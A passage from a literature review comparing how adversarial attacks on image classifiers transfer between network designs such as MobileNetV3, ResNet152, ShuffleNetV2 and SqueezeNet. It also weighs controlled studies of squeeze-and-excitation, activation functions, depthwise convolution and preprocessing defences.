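MobileNetV3-Large also did slightly better than ResNet152 in this experiment. Its fooling rate averaged 71.1% over the 40 generators, compared with 75.7% for ResNet152, which had the higher rate with 28 of them. Among the earlier attacks, GAP, CDA and BIA fooled MobileNetV3-Large more often, while LTP fooled ResNet152 more. ResNet152 was three points more accurate without an attack, so the two networks aren't as closely matched as in Awad and colleagues' study. Still, a network that was hurt clearly more than ResNet152 by attacks from EfficientNet-B0 or ViT-Tiny can do as well as ResNet152, or better, against attacks from VGG16. A ranking of targets based on a single surrogate, or even a single attack, can easily be misleading.

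### Convolutional networks and transformers

The gap between the 84.0% fooling rate on convolutional networks and the 25.0% rate on transformers partly reflects a difference in accuracy. All seven transformers have clean accuracies of at least 80%, while the convolutional group includes the less accurate SqueezeNet and AlexNet. But Nakka and Alahi also tested ConvNeXt and the transformer DeiT, which have almost equal accuracies of 84.05% and 84.01%. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network from 2022, though the paper puts it in the hybrid group. NAT's top generator fooled ConvNeXt on 70.9% of pictures and DeiT on 20.5%.

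This suggests that architecture matters a great deal when the surrogate is VGG16. The important difference seems to be between convolutional networks and transformers, since ConvNeXt also uses depthwise convolutions and was still easy to fool. The five small convolutional networks in the table were at least as easy to fool as the other eleven networks in the convolutional group, with average fooling rates of 87.8% and 82.4% respectively for the top generator.

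Awad and colleagues' results also show a divide between convolutional networks and transformers, but a weaker one. ViT-Base lost 47.7% of its accuracy to adversarial examples crafted on EfficientNet-B0, and MobileNetV3-Large lost 64.1% to examples crafted on ViT-Tiny. The larger budget and the different attack may both have helped the examples transfer. ViT-Base was the only target that lost more accuracy to examples from ViT-Tiny than to those from any of the convolutional surrogates.

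### Training, input size and the perturbation budget

Training could explain much of what looks like an effect of design. ResNet-RS152 is a ResNet with an updated training recipe and a few changes to the network, including squeeze-and-excitation. In Awad and colleagues' experiment, its relative accuracy loss was 6.5 to 14.7 points smaller than ResNet152's, depending on the surrogate. MobileNetV3-Large's loss was 10.5 to 15.1 points larger than ResNet152's for the three surrogates that did more damage to MobileNetV3-Large. Updating a design can therefore make nearly as much difference as switching to another one.

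ResNet-RS152 also combines changes to the training recipe and the design, so it isn't clear how much of its advantage comes from training. The only certain way to find out whether MobileNetV3's blocks make it more vulnerable than ResNet152 is to train both networks with the same recipe, which isn't possible with the downloaded weights that Awad and colleagues used.

Input size is another complication. EfficientNet-B7 reaches about 84% accuracy on 600 by 600 pixel pictures, the size Google designed it for, but Awad and colleagues report only 76.20%. They trained their own networks on 224 by 224 pixel pictures and may have tested the downloaded EfficientNet-B7 at that size too. If so, its accuracy was already reduced before the attack began, and its margins were probably thinner than usual. MobileNetV3-Large and ResNet152 both normally take 224 by 224 pixel pictures, so this problem shouldn't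 affect the comparison between them.

The size of the budget may matter even more, because a large budget can reverse a ranking. Suppose a surrogate's attack needs a budget of 2/255 to fool target X on half of the pictures and 20/255 on the other half, but needs 8/255 to fool target Y on any picture. At 4/255, the attack fools X on half of the pictures and Y on none. At 16/255, it still fools X on only half, but it fools Y on all of them.

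Awad and colleagues report transfer results only at 16/255, and Nakka and Alahi only at 10/255. Both are well above the 4/255 that Djilani and colleagues recommend. At 16/255, attacks transferred from EfficientNet-B0 reduced accuracy to about 5% on MobileNetV3-Large and about 16% on ResNet152. MobileNetV3-Large may also do worse at 4/255, or the two networks may be about equal there and differ only under larger perturbations.

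## Small networks compared with one another

Small networks are much closer in size to one another than MobileNetV3-Large is to ResNet152, but they still differ in design, training and accuracy. El Khayati, Semma and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct comparison in *Threats to Arabic Handwriting Recognition*, where they attacked four small networks trained to recognise handwritten letters.

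### Four networks reading Arabic letters

The networks are MobileNetV3-Small, SqueezeNet 1.1, ShuffleNetV2 and MnasNet, and they have between 1.2 and 2.5 million parameters. ShuffleNetV2 is another design for phones. Most of its blocks process half of the channels, leave the other half alone, and then mix the two halves. El Khayati and colleagues used ShuffleNetV2 and MnasNet with half the usual number of channels, but MobileNetV3-Small and SqueezeNet at full width. (Their results call MobileNetV3-Small simply "MobileNet".)

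The study used two handwriting datasets. IFHCDB contains Farsi characters and digits, but the study kept only the Arabic characters. Its test set has 12,440 images of 77 by 95 pixels. AHCD contains isolated Arabic letters, and its test set has 3,360 images of 32 by 32 pixels.

For each network, El Khayati and colleagues tried training from scratch, fine-tuning all the layers and fine-tuning half of them, then attacked the version that did best on the test images. They don't say which method worked best for which network, so one of the four may have started from ImageNet weights and another from random ones.

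FGSM and PGD examples were computed on EfficientNet and then tested on the four targets. Square Attack, Pixle and Gaussian noise were applied to the targets directly. Gaussian noise adds a random number to every pixel and needs no surrogate or queries. The table gives accuracy under the transferred PGD attack.

| Network | IFHCDB, clean | IFHCDB, PGD | Relative loss | AHCD, clean | AHCD, PGD | Relative loss |
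|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small | 98.08% | 85.21% | 13.1% | 94.91% | 50.01% | 47.3% |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 95.01% | 58.83% | 38.1% | 95.00% | 65.73% | 30.8% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 97.82% | 10.92% | 88.8% | 95.15% | 17.80% | 81.3% |
| MnasNet | 91.97% | 3.98% | 95.7% | 86.13% | 19.83% | 77.0% |

Under attack, MobileNet was 26 points ahead of SqueezeNet on IFHCDB but 16 points behind it on AHCD. The test sets are large enough that the choice of test images can't explain gaps of this size, but chance variation in training could. ShuffleNet and MnasNet did badly on both datasets. El Khayati and colleagues conclude that these two are the most vulnerable and that MobileNet and SqueezeNet are moderately resilient.

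### Problems with the transferred results

The other attacks give reasons to doubt that conclusion. The figures below are again accuracies under attack.

| Collection and network | Gaussian noise | Square Attack | Pixle | FGSM, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFHCDB, MobileNetV3-Small | 28.17% | 23.85% | 0.02% | 85.10% |
| IFHCDB, SqueezeNet 1.1 | 46.27% | 41.81% | 0.00% | 58.09% |
| IFHCDB, ShuffleNetV2 | 28.99% | 24.88% | 0.00% | 10.93% |
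| IFHCDB, MnasNet | 24.70% | 9.60% | 5.42% | 3.95% |
| AHCD, MobileNetV3-Small | 3.54% | 3.54% | 0.21% | 50.19% |
| AHCD, SqueezeNet 1.1 | 7.65% | 5.69% | 84.13% | 65.73% |
| AHCD, ShuffleNetV2 | 3.57% | 3.54% | 0.51% | 17.80% |
| AHCD, MnasNet | 9.05% | 2.80% | 0.06% | 19.62% |

FGSM and PGD gave accuracies within 0.74 points of each other in every case, and their results for SqueezeNet and ShuffleNet on AHCD are identical to two decimal places. FGSM takes one large step and PGD takes many small ones, so they usually produce different perturbations, which tend to transfer differently. Shumilin (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against On-Device Violent Image Classification Deep Learning Models*, tested two networks small enough for phones, SwiftFormer-S and RepViT-M1.1, on recognising violent pictures. Both were attacked with FGSM and Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size,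 using the same budget of 0.015 (just under 4/255).

FGSM examples made on SwiftFormer fooled RepViT 29% of the time, and Auto-PGD examples fooled it 78% of the time. Examples made on RepViT fooled SwiftFormer 89% of the time with FGSM and 36% with Auto-PGD. RepViT was therefore harder to fool than SwiftFormer with FGSM but easier with Auto-PGD. Shumilin used only 100 images and counted only examples that had fooled the surrogate, but gaps of around 50 points are too large to be explained by the small sample.

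*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) is one apparent precedent for the agreement between FGSM and PGD. It transferred attacks between larger networks on medical images, and every method that used a single surrogate had an average success rate between 80.5% and 81.4%. But these averages cover many networks, budgets and datasets, so they can hide large differences between individual pairs. The study also used ImageNet networks without fine-tuning them for medical images and counted every wrong answer as a success, so many images may have counted as successes regardless of the attack.

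In the handwriting experiment, PGD might have taken so few steps, or such long ones, that it amounted to FGSM. Most of the damage might instead have come from something other than the attack, such as a difference in how the software scaled images for EfficientNet and for the targets.

*Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, 2026) reports that FGSM examples transferred between MobileNetV2 and ResNet50 with 100% success in both directions and at every budget. At the smallest budget, about an eighth of 1/255, FGSM computed on the target itself succeeded only 90.8% of the time against MobileNetV2 and 94.2% against ResNet50. A transferred one-step attack is unlikely to beat a direct one of the same size. But ResNet50 might have misclassified the images even without an attack if they were scaled for MobileNetV2.

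El Khayati and colleagues could rule this out by running their transfer procedure with a budget of zero. If ShuffleNet's accuracy on IFHCDB still fell from 98% to about 11%, the attack wouldn't be the cause.

Gaussian noise did more damage than transferred PGD in six of the eight comparisons. By the first-order estimate, a perturbation from even a poorly aligned surrogate should do far more damage than random noise of the same size, so the noise was probably much larger than the PGD perturbations. Training on clean strokes against a plain background may have left the networks easily confused by fairly faint noise, but this doesn't explain why noise was the stronger attack, because FGSM also changes nearly every pixel, including the background.

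Several AHCD results are what a network would score by guessing. Arabic has 28 letters, so if the test set contains equal numbers of each, a network that always gives the same answer will be right on 120 of the 3,360 images, or 3.57%. ShuffleNet scored exactly that under Gaussian noise. MobileNet scored 3.54%, one image fewer, and both networks scored 3.54% under Square Attack. The most likely explanation is that each network classified the altered images as the same letter. Square Attack is supposed to search for a wrong answer to each image separately, so it should have caused errors on that letter too, as Pixle nearly always did.

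El Khayati and colleagues report no perturbation budget, noise level or query limit, so readers can't check whether the attacks were comparable in strength. They also don't say how many times they trained each network. Some of the transferred figures aren't possible shares of 3,360 images. MobileNet's 50.01%, for example, lies between 1,680 correct answers (50.00%) and 1,681 (50.03%). These figures may be averages over batches or repeated runs, but the paper doesn't mention either.

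The gap between MobileNet and ShuffleNet is also hard to explain by their designs. Their accuracies differed by no more than about one point under each of the three direct attacks on both collections, which suggests that the two networks are about equally sensitive. Under transferred PGD on IFHCDB, however, their accuracies differed by 74 points. If sensitivity doesn't account for this, the other factor in the first-order estimate is alignment with EfficientNet, and ShuffleNet would have to be much better aligned with it than MobileNet is. But of the two, only MobileNetV3 has blocks that closely resemble EfficientNet's.

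### SqueezeNet and Pixle

Pixle reduced accuracy to less than 6% in seven of the eight cases, but SqueezeNet kept an accuracy of 84.13% on AHCD. Chance in the choice of test images would change this figure by a point or two at most. El Khayati and colleagues suggest that SqueezeNet generalises better on simpler or less noisy data. However, MobileNet and ShuffleNet had almost the same clean accuracy as SqueezeNet on AHCD, and Pixle fooled both almost every time. Pixle also reduced SqueezeNet's accuracy to zero on IFHCDB.

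The resistance may arise because Pixle uses the probability of the correct label to guide its search. If a network is so confident that the computer rounds this probability to exactly 1, most rearrangements seem to make no difference, and the search has no guidance. Square Attack usually compares the network's raw scores, which don't have this problem, and it reduced the same SqueezeNet's accuracy to 5.69%. This explanation is a guess, but it would be easy to test by rerunning Pixle on the raw scores.

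To trust the result, one would need to train SqueezeNet on AHCD perhaps ten times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the images, and attack each version with several random seeds. The other three networks would need the same treatment, since one of their training runs might also be an outlier. The query limit also matters, because if accuracy keeps falling as Pixle gets more queries, SqueezeNet only slows the attack down.

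If all ten versions stayed above 80%, SqueezeNet's resistance would be repeatable on these letters. Shrinking the IFHCDB images to 32 by 32 pixels would then show whether image size is responsible. If only two or three versions resisted and the rest fell far below 80%, the published figure would be the result of chance variation in training.

### The same four networks on ImageNet

*The strength of Nesterov's accelerated gradient in boosting transferability* (Lin and Long, 2025) attacked the same four designs, at the same widths, on 500 ImageNet images. It used public PyTorch weights and a perturbation budget of 4/255, and EfficientNet-B0 was one of the surrogates. This makes it a useful check on the handwriting results.

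The study also tested its own attack, Diff-AdaNAG, alongside PGD. At each step, Diff-AdaNAG cleans the altered image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures, and then computes the surrogate's gradient on the cleaned image. It carries over momentum from earlier steps and, instead of taking the sign of the gradient, adjusts the step for each colour value based on the size of its past gradients.

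Lin and Long count every misclassified image as a success, apparently including images that the target would have misclassified without an attack. The lowest success rate among their attacks on a target is therefore a rough upper limit on that target's ordinary error rate. The table includes this lowest rate for comparison.

| Target | Lowest rate from any surrogate | PGD from EfficientNet-B0 | Diff-AdaNAG from EfficientNet-B0 |
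|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small | 38.2% | 44.6% | 62.6% |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 45.2% | 51.8% | 62.6% |
| ShuffleNetV2, half width | 46.6% | 49.4% | 59.0% |
| MnasNet, half width | 38.6% | 50.0% | 70.2% |

Diff-AdaNAG raised the rate above this baseline by 31.6 points for MnasNet, 24.4 for MobileNet, 17.4 for SqueezeNet and 12.4 for ShuffleNet. MnasNet was the easiest target, as it was on IFHCDB, followed by MobileNet. ShuffleNet was the hardest, although it collapsed on both sets of letters. With 500 pictures, the gap between SqueezeNet and ShuffleNet could be due to chance, but the gap between MobileNet and ShuffleNet probably isn't.

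EfficientNet-B0 was also the best of the eleven surrogates for attacking MobileNetV3-Small, followed closely by MnasNet at 62.0% and then by ResNet-18 at 52.2%. The two best surrogates use the same kind of block as MobileNetV3, which is consistent with the advantage Awad and colleagues found for EfficientNet-B0 against MobileNetV3-Large.

### Why MobileNetV3 survives on letters and collapses on photographs

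MobileNetV3-Small kept 85% accuracy on IFHCDB against adversarial examples from EfficientNet. MobileNetV3-Large kept about 5% on ImageNet, in an experiment that differed in almost every respect.

| | Awad and colleagues | El Khayati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | MobileNetV3-Large | MobileNetV3-Small |
| Surrogate | EfficientNet-B0 | EfficientNet, version not stated |
| Attack | MIG, with momentum and averaged gradients | FGSM and PGD |
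| Budget | 16/255 | Not stated |
| Images | Colour photographs in 1,000 categories | Handwritten letters in far fewer categories |
| Target's weights | Public, trained on ImageNet | Trained or fine-tuned on letters |

The version of MobileNetV3 is probably not the main reason, since Lin and Long found the small version vulnerable to attacks generated on EfficientNet-B0 as well. The strength of the attack matters more. In their experiment, plain PGD raised the success rate against MobileNetV3-Small by only 6.4 points above the baseline, about a quarter of what Diff-AdaNAG added with the same budget. A weak PGD attack could therefore leave MobileNetV3-Small at 85% on the letters even if the network is not especially robust.

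The task may also have made the network harder to fool, since a network that is 98% accurate on a few dozen letters probably has wide margins. Several of the app classifiers that Zhou and colleagues attacked were likewise much harder to fool than the one for ImageNet.

But neither a weak attack nor wide margins would explain why ShuffleNet lost 89% of its accuracy on IFHCDB. ShuffleNet was nearly as accurate as MobileNet before the attack, and Lin and Long's PGD examples from EfficientNet-B0 barely affected it. Its collapse, rather than MobileNet's survival, may be the unusual result. The cause seems more likely to be a difference in how the two networks were trained, or a fault in the transfer procedure, than ShuffleNet's design.

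Results on traffic signs support this, although they come from attacks with full access to the networks. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) trained eight networks with the same settings on American and German signs. Like letters, traffic signs have few categories and simple shapes. The attacks changed only parts of a sign, as stickers would, and aimed to make each network classify the sign as a particular wrong one.

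A comparison of eight networks describes MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 as resistant, and EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet18 as vulnerable. The easiest network to fool was the smallest, a simple design with 0.7 million parameters that earlier sign studies had often used. However, the comparison used only two kinds of sign, and it counted a network as having resisted even if it gave a wrong answer, as long as that wasn't the answer the attacker wanted.

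### Query attacks and network depth

Researchers had tried other query attacks on small networks before they tried Pixle and Square Attack. *From Attack to Defense* (Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2024) compared MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 with six larger networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one from each category, that all eight networks classified correctly.

The comparison used three attacks that stop soon after the network's answer changes. SimBA makes small changes to the image and keeps those that lower the probability of the correct label. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump need only the network's predicted label. They start from an image that the network already gets wrong and gradually move it closer to the original while the answer stays wrong. HopSkipJump also tries many small changes near the decision boundary to estimate the best direction to move.

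Juraev and colleagues measured the noise each attack needed as 1 minus the structural similarity between the original and altered images. A score of 0 means the images are identical, and a higher score means the network is more robust.

| Network | Parameters | Layers | SimBA | HopSkipJump | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNetV2 | 2.3 million | 65 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.017 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.5 million | 53 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.031 |
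| GoogLeNet | 6.6 million | 22 | 0.045 | 0.081 | 0.088 |
| Xception | 22.9 million | 71 | 0.050 | 0.083 | 0.088 |
| ResNet-152 | 60.2 million | 152 | 0.039 | 0.055 | 0.062 |
| VGG-19 | 143.7 million | 19 | 0.035 | 0.024 | 0.027 |

Fooling ShuffleNetV2 took the least noise in every column. MobileNetV2 came next under SimBA, but under HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack it needed slightly more noise than VGG-19, which has 41 times as many parameters. The spread around each average is large. For MobileNetV2 under HopSkipJump, it is 0.038 around an average of 0.028. If this is the variation between pictures, the averages are fairly precise, but there must be many pictures on which ShuffleNetV2 was harder to fool than MobileNetV2.

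ShuffleNetV2 scored low here but resisted Lin and Long's transferred attacks. These results could both hold if it has thin margins but aligns poorly with the surrogate models Lin and Long used. However, the two studies used different widths of ShuffleNetV2 and different versions of MobileNet, so this is only a possible explanation.

Juraev and colleagues are best known for another result, that deeper networks take more noise to fool. For one picture of an airship, HopSkipJump needed 8.4% noise against ResNet-18, 16.3% against ResNet-50 and 28.6% against ResNet-152. They repeated the depth experiment ten times, but on the same downloaded ImageNet networks, so the repetitions don't measure how much the results depend on training. Deeper ResNets are also more accurate, which may widen their margins.

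Depth doesn't predict robustness across network families. ShuffleNetV2 has 65 layers and was the easiest to fool, while GoogLeNet, with 22, was among the hardest. Knowing that MobileNetV2 has 53 layers therefore doesn't help much in predicting how well it will resist a query attack.

The ranking also varies by dataset. On CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack needed more noise against the two small networks than against the larger ones. SimBA needed the most noise against the medium-sized networks, as it had on ImageNet. Juraev and colleagues trained every network in the CIFAR experiments from scratch for 200 rounds, with the same batch size and learning rate. Some of the small networks' weakness on ImageNet may therefore come from how their public weights were trained, although the smaller images and fewer categories could also have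 changed the ranking.

Which of Shumilin's two small networks is easier to fool also depends on the attack. HopSkipJump, a query attack, fooled RepViT on 77% of the pictures and SwiftFormer on 34%, within the same budget as the transferred attacks. Transferred Auto-PGD also fooled RepViT more often, but transferred FGSM fooled SwiftFormer more often. HopSkipJump took about 330 seconds for each successful picture, compared with 4 seconds for Auto-PGD on a network whose weights the attacker had.

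## Experiments that change one design choice

Comparing ResNet152 with MobileNetV3-Large can't separate the effects of depth, width, blocks, activation functions, squeeze-and-excitation and training. Adding more networks helps only to a limited extent, because the same design choices tend to appear together. Three of the eight networks that Awad and colleagues attacked, MobileNetV3-Large, EfficientNet-B7 and EfficientNetV2-L, combine depthwise convolutions, inverted residuals, squeeze-and-excitation and a swish-type activation, so an effect of any one of these would appear in all three.

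Researchers have run several controlled experiments that change one component and keep the rest of the network and the training recipe the same. They mostly wanted to find out which components help adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples generated during training, so they attacked the trained networks with full access. Such attacks measure how sensitive a target is but not how well its gradients align with a surrogate's, and a component could change that alignment without changing the sensitivity. The MobileNets in apps have also usually had standard training, so most of these results are indirect evidence about transfer.

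### Squeeze-and-excitation

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EasyRobust*, adversarially trained ResNets with and without squeeze-and-excitation on ImageNet. They attacked 5,000 images at a budget of 4/255 with AutoAttack, which combines three full-access attacks with Square Attack. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, made the same change to ResNet-50 and attacked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with ten steps of PGD at 4/255.

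| Network and study | Clean accuracy, without → with | Accuracy under attack, without → with | Change under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Mao and colleagues | 65.10% → 66.68% | 34.90% → 33.56% | −1.34 points |
| ResNet-101, Mao and colleagues | 69.51% → 71.11% | 41.04% → 37.18% | −3.86 points |
| ResNet-50, Peng and colleagues | 56.05% → 57.83% | 30.59% → 32.64% | +2.05 points |

Squeeze-and-excitation raised clean accuracy every time, but the two studies found conflicting effects under attack. The 1.34-point drop for ResNet-50 equals 67 images and could be due to the choice of test images. The other two changes are too large to be explained that way, but chance variation between training runs might explain them.

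Peng and colleagues suggest that accuracy under attack depends on the reduction ratio, the factor by which the subnetwork's inner layer is narrower than the set of channels it rescales. They tried ratios from 2 to 64 in a wide ResNet, and accuracy under attack fell as the ratio rose. Above 32, the network did worse than one without squeeze-and-excitation. Their ResNet-50 used a ratio of 4, as does MobileNetV3. Mao and colleagues don't report their ratio. A higher one could explain the disagreement, as could their different training method.

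*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) found that plain squeeze-and-excitation hurt results on CIFAR-10, and it proposes a variant with an extra shortcut around the component. Peng and colleagues point out that this earlier study tested only a reduction ratio of 16.

None of these experiments measured transfer. Agrawal, Sonbhadra and colleagues (2021) measured it in *Impact of Attention on Adversarial Robustness of Image Classification Models*, using standard training. They added CBAM to ResNet-50. CBAM rescales channels much as MobileNetV3's squeeze-and-excitation does, but then also rescales positions within the image. The table gives accuracies under FGSM with ε = 0.05, or about 13/255. Fashion MNIST contains small grey pictures of clothes.

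| Dataset | Full access, plain | Full access, with CBAM | Transfer from VGG-16, plain | Transfer from VGG-16, with CBAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13.57% | 0.37% | 25.57% | 28.07% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.40% | 19.29% | 16.23% | 15.74% |
| Fashion MNIST | 42.42% | 17.59% | 58.83% | 54.67% |

On Fashion MNIST, CBAM lowered accuracy by 25 points under the full-access attack but by only four under the transferred one. On CIFAR-100, its six-point advantage disappeared under the transferred attack. Five steps of full-access PGD fooled the plain network on 99.8% of images and the CBAM version on 87.4%, but when VGG-16 was the surrogate, both error rates were about 72%. Full-access results therefore seem to be poor predictors of how a component affects transfer.

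CBAM didn't consistently help or hurt against transferred attacks. When Agrawal and colleagues doubled the FGSM budget on Fashion MNIST to 0.1, the version with CBAM did better than the plain one (25.0% versus 17.5%), but it did worse against transferred PGD at every number of steps they tried.

They suggest that CBAM helps when there are many categories, because it looked best on CIFAR-100. One dataset with 100 categories and two with ten are weak evidence for that. Their CIFAR-10 transfer results are also inconsistent with their full-access results. With no perturbation, the plain network scores 83.03% in the full-access experiment and 74.22% in the transfer experiment, so the two either used different networks or prepared the images differently.

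### Activation functions

Smooth activation functions have a fairly good record in adversarial training. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that replacing ReLU in ResNet-50 raised accuracy under attack from 33% to at least 38.7%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Peng and colleagues tested five replacements, also in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. SiLU is another name for swish, the function that hard-swish approximates. GELU is a similar smooth curve, and the functions whose names begin with P have a shape that the network learns.

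| Activation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD at 4/255 | Change from ReLU under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 56.05% | 30.59% | – |
| GELU | 57.48% | 33.12% | +2.53 points |
| SiLU (swish) | 58.19% | 34.07% | +3.48 points |
| PReLU | 55.81% | 30.38% | −0.21 points |
| PSiLU | 56.38% | 33.76% | +3.17 points |
| PSSiLU | 57.43% | 32.22% | +1.63 points |

The gains on CIFAR-10 are smaller. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), swish beats ReLU by 0.8 points without extra training images and by 1.13 points with them. The other functions ranked differently in those two settings, and the paper still describes ReLU as a good choice. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* likewise finds that the benefit depends on the dataset and on training details, such as which parameters receive weight decay.

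Peng and colleagues didn't test hard-swish, and their result for swish may not apply to it. The slope of swish changes gradually everywhere, while that of hard-swish jumps by 0.5 at x = −3 and again at x = 3. ReLU's slope makes a single jump of 1, so hard-swish falls between swish and ReLU in smoothness.

More fundamentally, a MobileNetV3 with standard training may not get these gains at all. The usual explanation for them is that smoother gradients help adversarial training find harder examples and make better weight updates, and standard training does not include that process.

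Activation functions also matter on the attacker's side, where the experiments do measure transfer. Backpropagation through a surrogate loses the gradient wherever ReLU has set a value to zero. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes LinBP, an attack that runs the surrogate normally but computes gradients as if it had no ReLU. *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability* (2023) replaces ReLU's slope with SiLU's during backpropagation. SiLU's slope is about 0.26 for an input of −0.5, so some of the gradient gets through. Neither method changes the surrogate's weights or outputs.

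The experiments in that paper, which use ResNet-50 as the surrogate and nine other networks as targets, support the idea that lost gradients weaken transfer. Lost gradients could be one reason EfficientNet-B0, which uses swish, was a stronger surrogate than MobileNetV2. MobileNetV2's ReLU6 blocks even more of the gradient than ReLU does, because its slope is also zero above 6. Testing this explanation would require computing MobileNetV2's gradients with a smoother slope and measuring how much EfficientNet-B0's lead shrinks.

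### Shortcuts

The best-known result on shortcuts, from *Skip Connections Matter* (2020), also concerns the surrogate. According to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks*, the paper found that shortcuts help an attacker generate highly transferable adversarial examples. A gradient can pass back through a shortcut without passing through the block's convolutions.

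The finding is that an attacker does well to choose a surrogate with shortcuts. It doesn't establish whether shortcuts make a target easier to fool, so SqueezeNet's lack of them is not evidence that it is a safer target. SqueezeNet's designers have already trained a suitable pair for testing this, one version with shortcuts and one without. The version with shortcuts is more accurate, so the test would have to allow for wider margins.

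### Depthwise convolution

In *Generalized Depthwise-Separable Convolutions for Adversarially Robust and Efficient Neural Networks*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2021) replaced standard convolutions with depthwise separable ones, the change most directly relevant to the MobileNets. They adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each type of convolution, then attacked both versions with 100 steps of full-access PGD at 8/255. They also trained ResNet-20, which has standard convolutions but is about as small as the separable ResNet-18.

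| Network | Size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 42.6 MB | 82.41% | 51.55% | 37.4% |
| ResNet-18, depthwise separable | 5.5 MB | 80.12% | 48.52% | 39.4% |
| ResNet-20, standard | 6.4 MB | 74.82% | 47.00% | 37.2% |

Separable convolutions lowered accuracy under attack by three points, but they also lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points and made the network nearly eight times smaller. Most of the loss under attack may be due to the network's smaller size. The separable network was more accurate than ResNet-20 both with and without an attack, although it lost a slightly larger share of its accuracy when attacked.

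Dbouk and Shanbhag also used less weight decay for their lightweight networks, apparently including the separable ResNet-18. Weight decay reduced gradient size in experiments by Demontis and colleagues, so this difference might explain part of the gap.

The paper's main method, which provides a second comparison, converts a trained network's standard convolutions without retraining into a more general separable form, where each channel may have several depthwise filters instead of one. Nine filters per channel are enough to reproduce any 3×3 convolution exactly, and the method uses fewer where the loss of precision is small. After conversion, ResNet-18's accuracy under attack fell from 51.55% to 50.98%, and VGG-16's rose from 48.92% to 49.56%.

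Filtering each channel separately before mixing them therefore makes little difference in itself. If depthwise convolution affects robustness, it must do so because it allows only one filter per channel, or because of what a network learns under that restriction.

### Width, depth and narrow layers

Only one experiment comes close to a fair test of depth. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) added two blocks to Inception v3, a large ImageNet network, and gave both versions standard training. Clean accuracy hardly changed, rising from 78.4% to 78.7%. Under a one-step attack with full access to the model, the original kept 30.8% accuracy at a budget of 2/255 and 29.5% at 16/255, while the deeper version kept 33.5% and 31.6%. The extra depth seems to have added two or three points under attack, with little of that due to higher clean accuracy, but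 they report only one network of each kind.

The evidence on width is harder to apply to MobileNet. Peng and colleagues found that reducing the number of channels in ResNet-50's first layer from 64 to 32 lowered accuracy under attack by 0.86 points, while increasing it to 96 raised accuracy by 1.47. They also found that, for a fixed number of parameters, adversarially trained networks did best when they were deeper and narrower than ResNet-50. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* reaches a similar conclusion for a fixed amount of computation. MobileNet's width multiplier, however, narrows the layers without adding depth to compensate. Su and colleagues attacked three widths of MobileNet but changed the input size at the same time.

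None of these studies altered a Fire module. The most similar design they include is the bottleneck block, the classical residual block that is narrow in the middle. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* finds that adversarially trained networks are more robust with bottleneck blocks than with plain blocks. This is mildly encouraging for SqueezeNet's robustness, but a bottleneck block has a shortcut that carries information past the narrow part, and a standard Fire module doesn't.

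Peng and colleagues also found that delaying the point at which ResNet-50 first shrinks its feature maps raised its accuracy under attack by 2.49 points. This may be relevant to SqueezeNet, because version 1.1 shrinks its maps earlier than version 1.0 does, with the same clean accuracy. Both versions are public, so testing them with the same transferred images would be easy, although their first layers also differ in the size and number of filters.

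### Does preprocessing fail on depthwise networks?

Mukta and colleagues make a stronger claim about depthwise design than any of the controlled experiments would support. They tested six ways of cleaning an attacked image before it enters the network: blurring, JPEG compression, median filtering, reducing the number of shades, shrinking and re-enlarging, and blurring followed by JPEG compression. They conclude that these methods partly protect ResNet50 but fail on MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 because the latter two use depthwise separable convolutions.

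The experiment used 500 pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, that ResNet50, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 all classified correctly. The attacker used FGSM with full access to each network but was assumed not to know about the preprocessing. The recovery rate is the share of attacked pictures that a network classifies correctly again after preprocessing. At ε = 0.001, the best recovery rates were 52.23% for ResNet50, 25.99% for MobileNetV2 and 0.6% for EfficientNet-B0.

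These percentages correspond to 246 of 471 pictures, 118 of 454 and 3 of 500. The denominators match the numbers of pictures on which the attack succeeded, so the rates apparently exclude the failures.

| Preprocessing | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 shades per colour | 52.23% | 16.30% | 0.20% |
| Blur, then JPEG | 31.21% | 25.99% | 0.00% |
| Gaussian blur | 29.09% | 17.62% | 0.40% |
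| Median filter | 22.08% | 13.22% | 0.00% |
| JPEG | 22.08% | 18.28% | 0.60% |
| Shrink and enlarge | 15.71% | 5.51% | 0.40% |

ResNet50 did better than MobileNetV2 with all six methods, but the gap is much larger for reduced shades than for the others. For JPEG, and for blur followed by JPEG, the gap could be due to chance. Reducing the number of shades also makes clean pictures harder to recognise, and EfficientNet-B0 classified only 57% of them correctly afterwards. Mukta and colleagues don't report this figure for the other two networks, so MobileNetV2 may be worse than ResNet50 at classifying pictures with few shades, whether or not they have been attacked.

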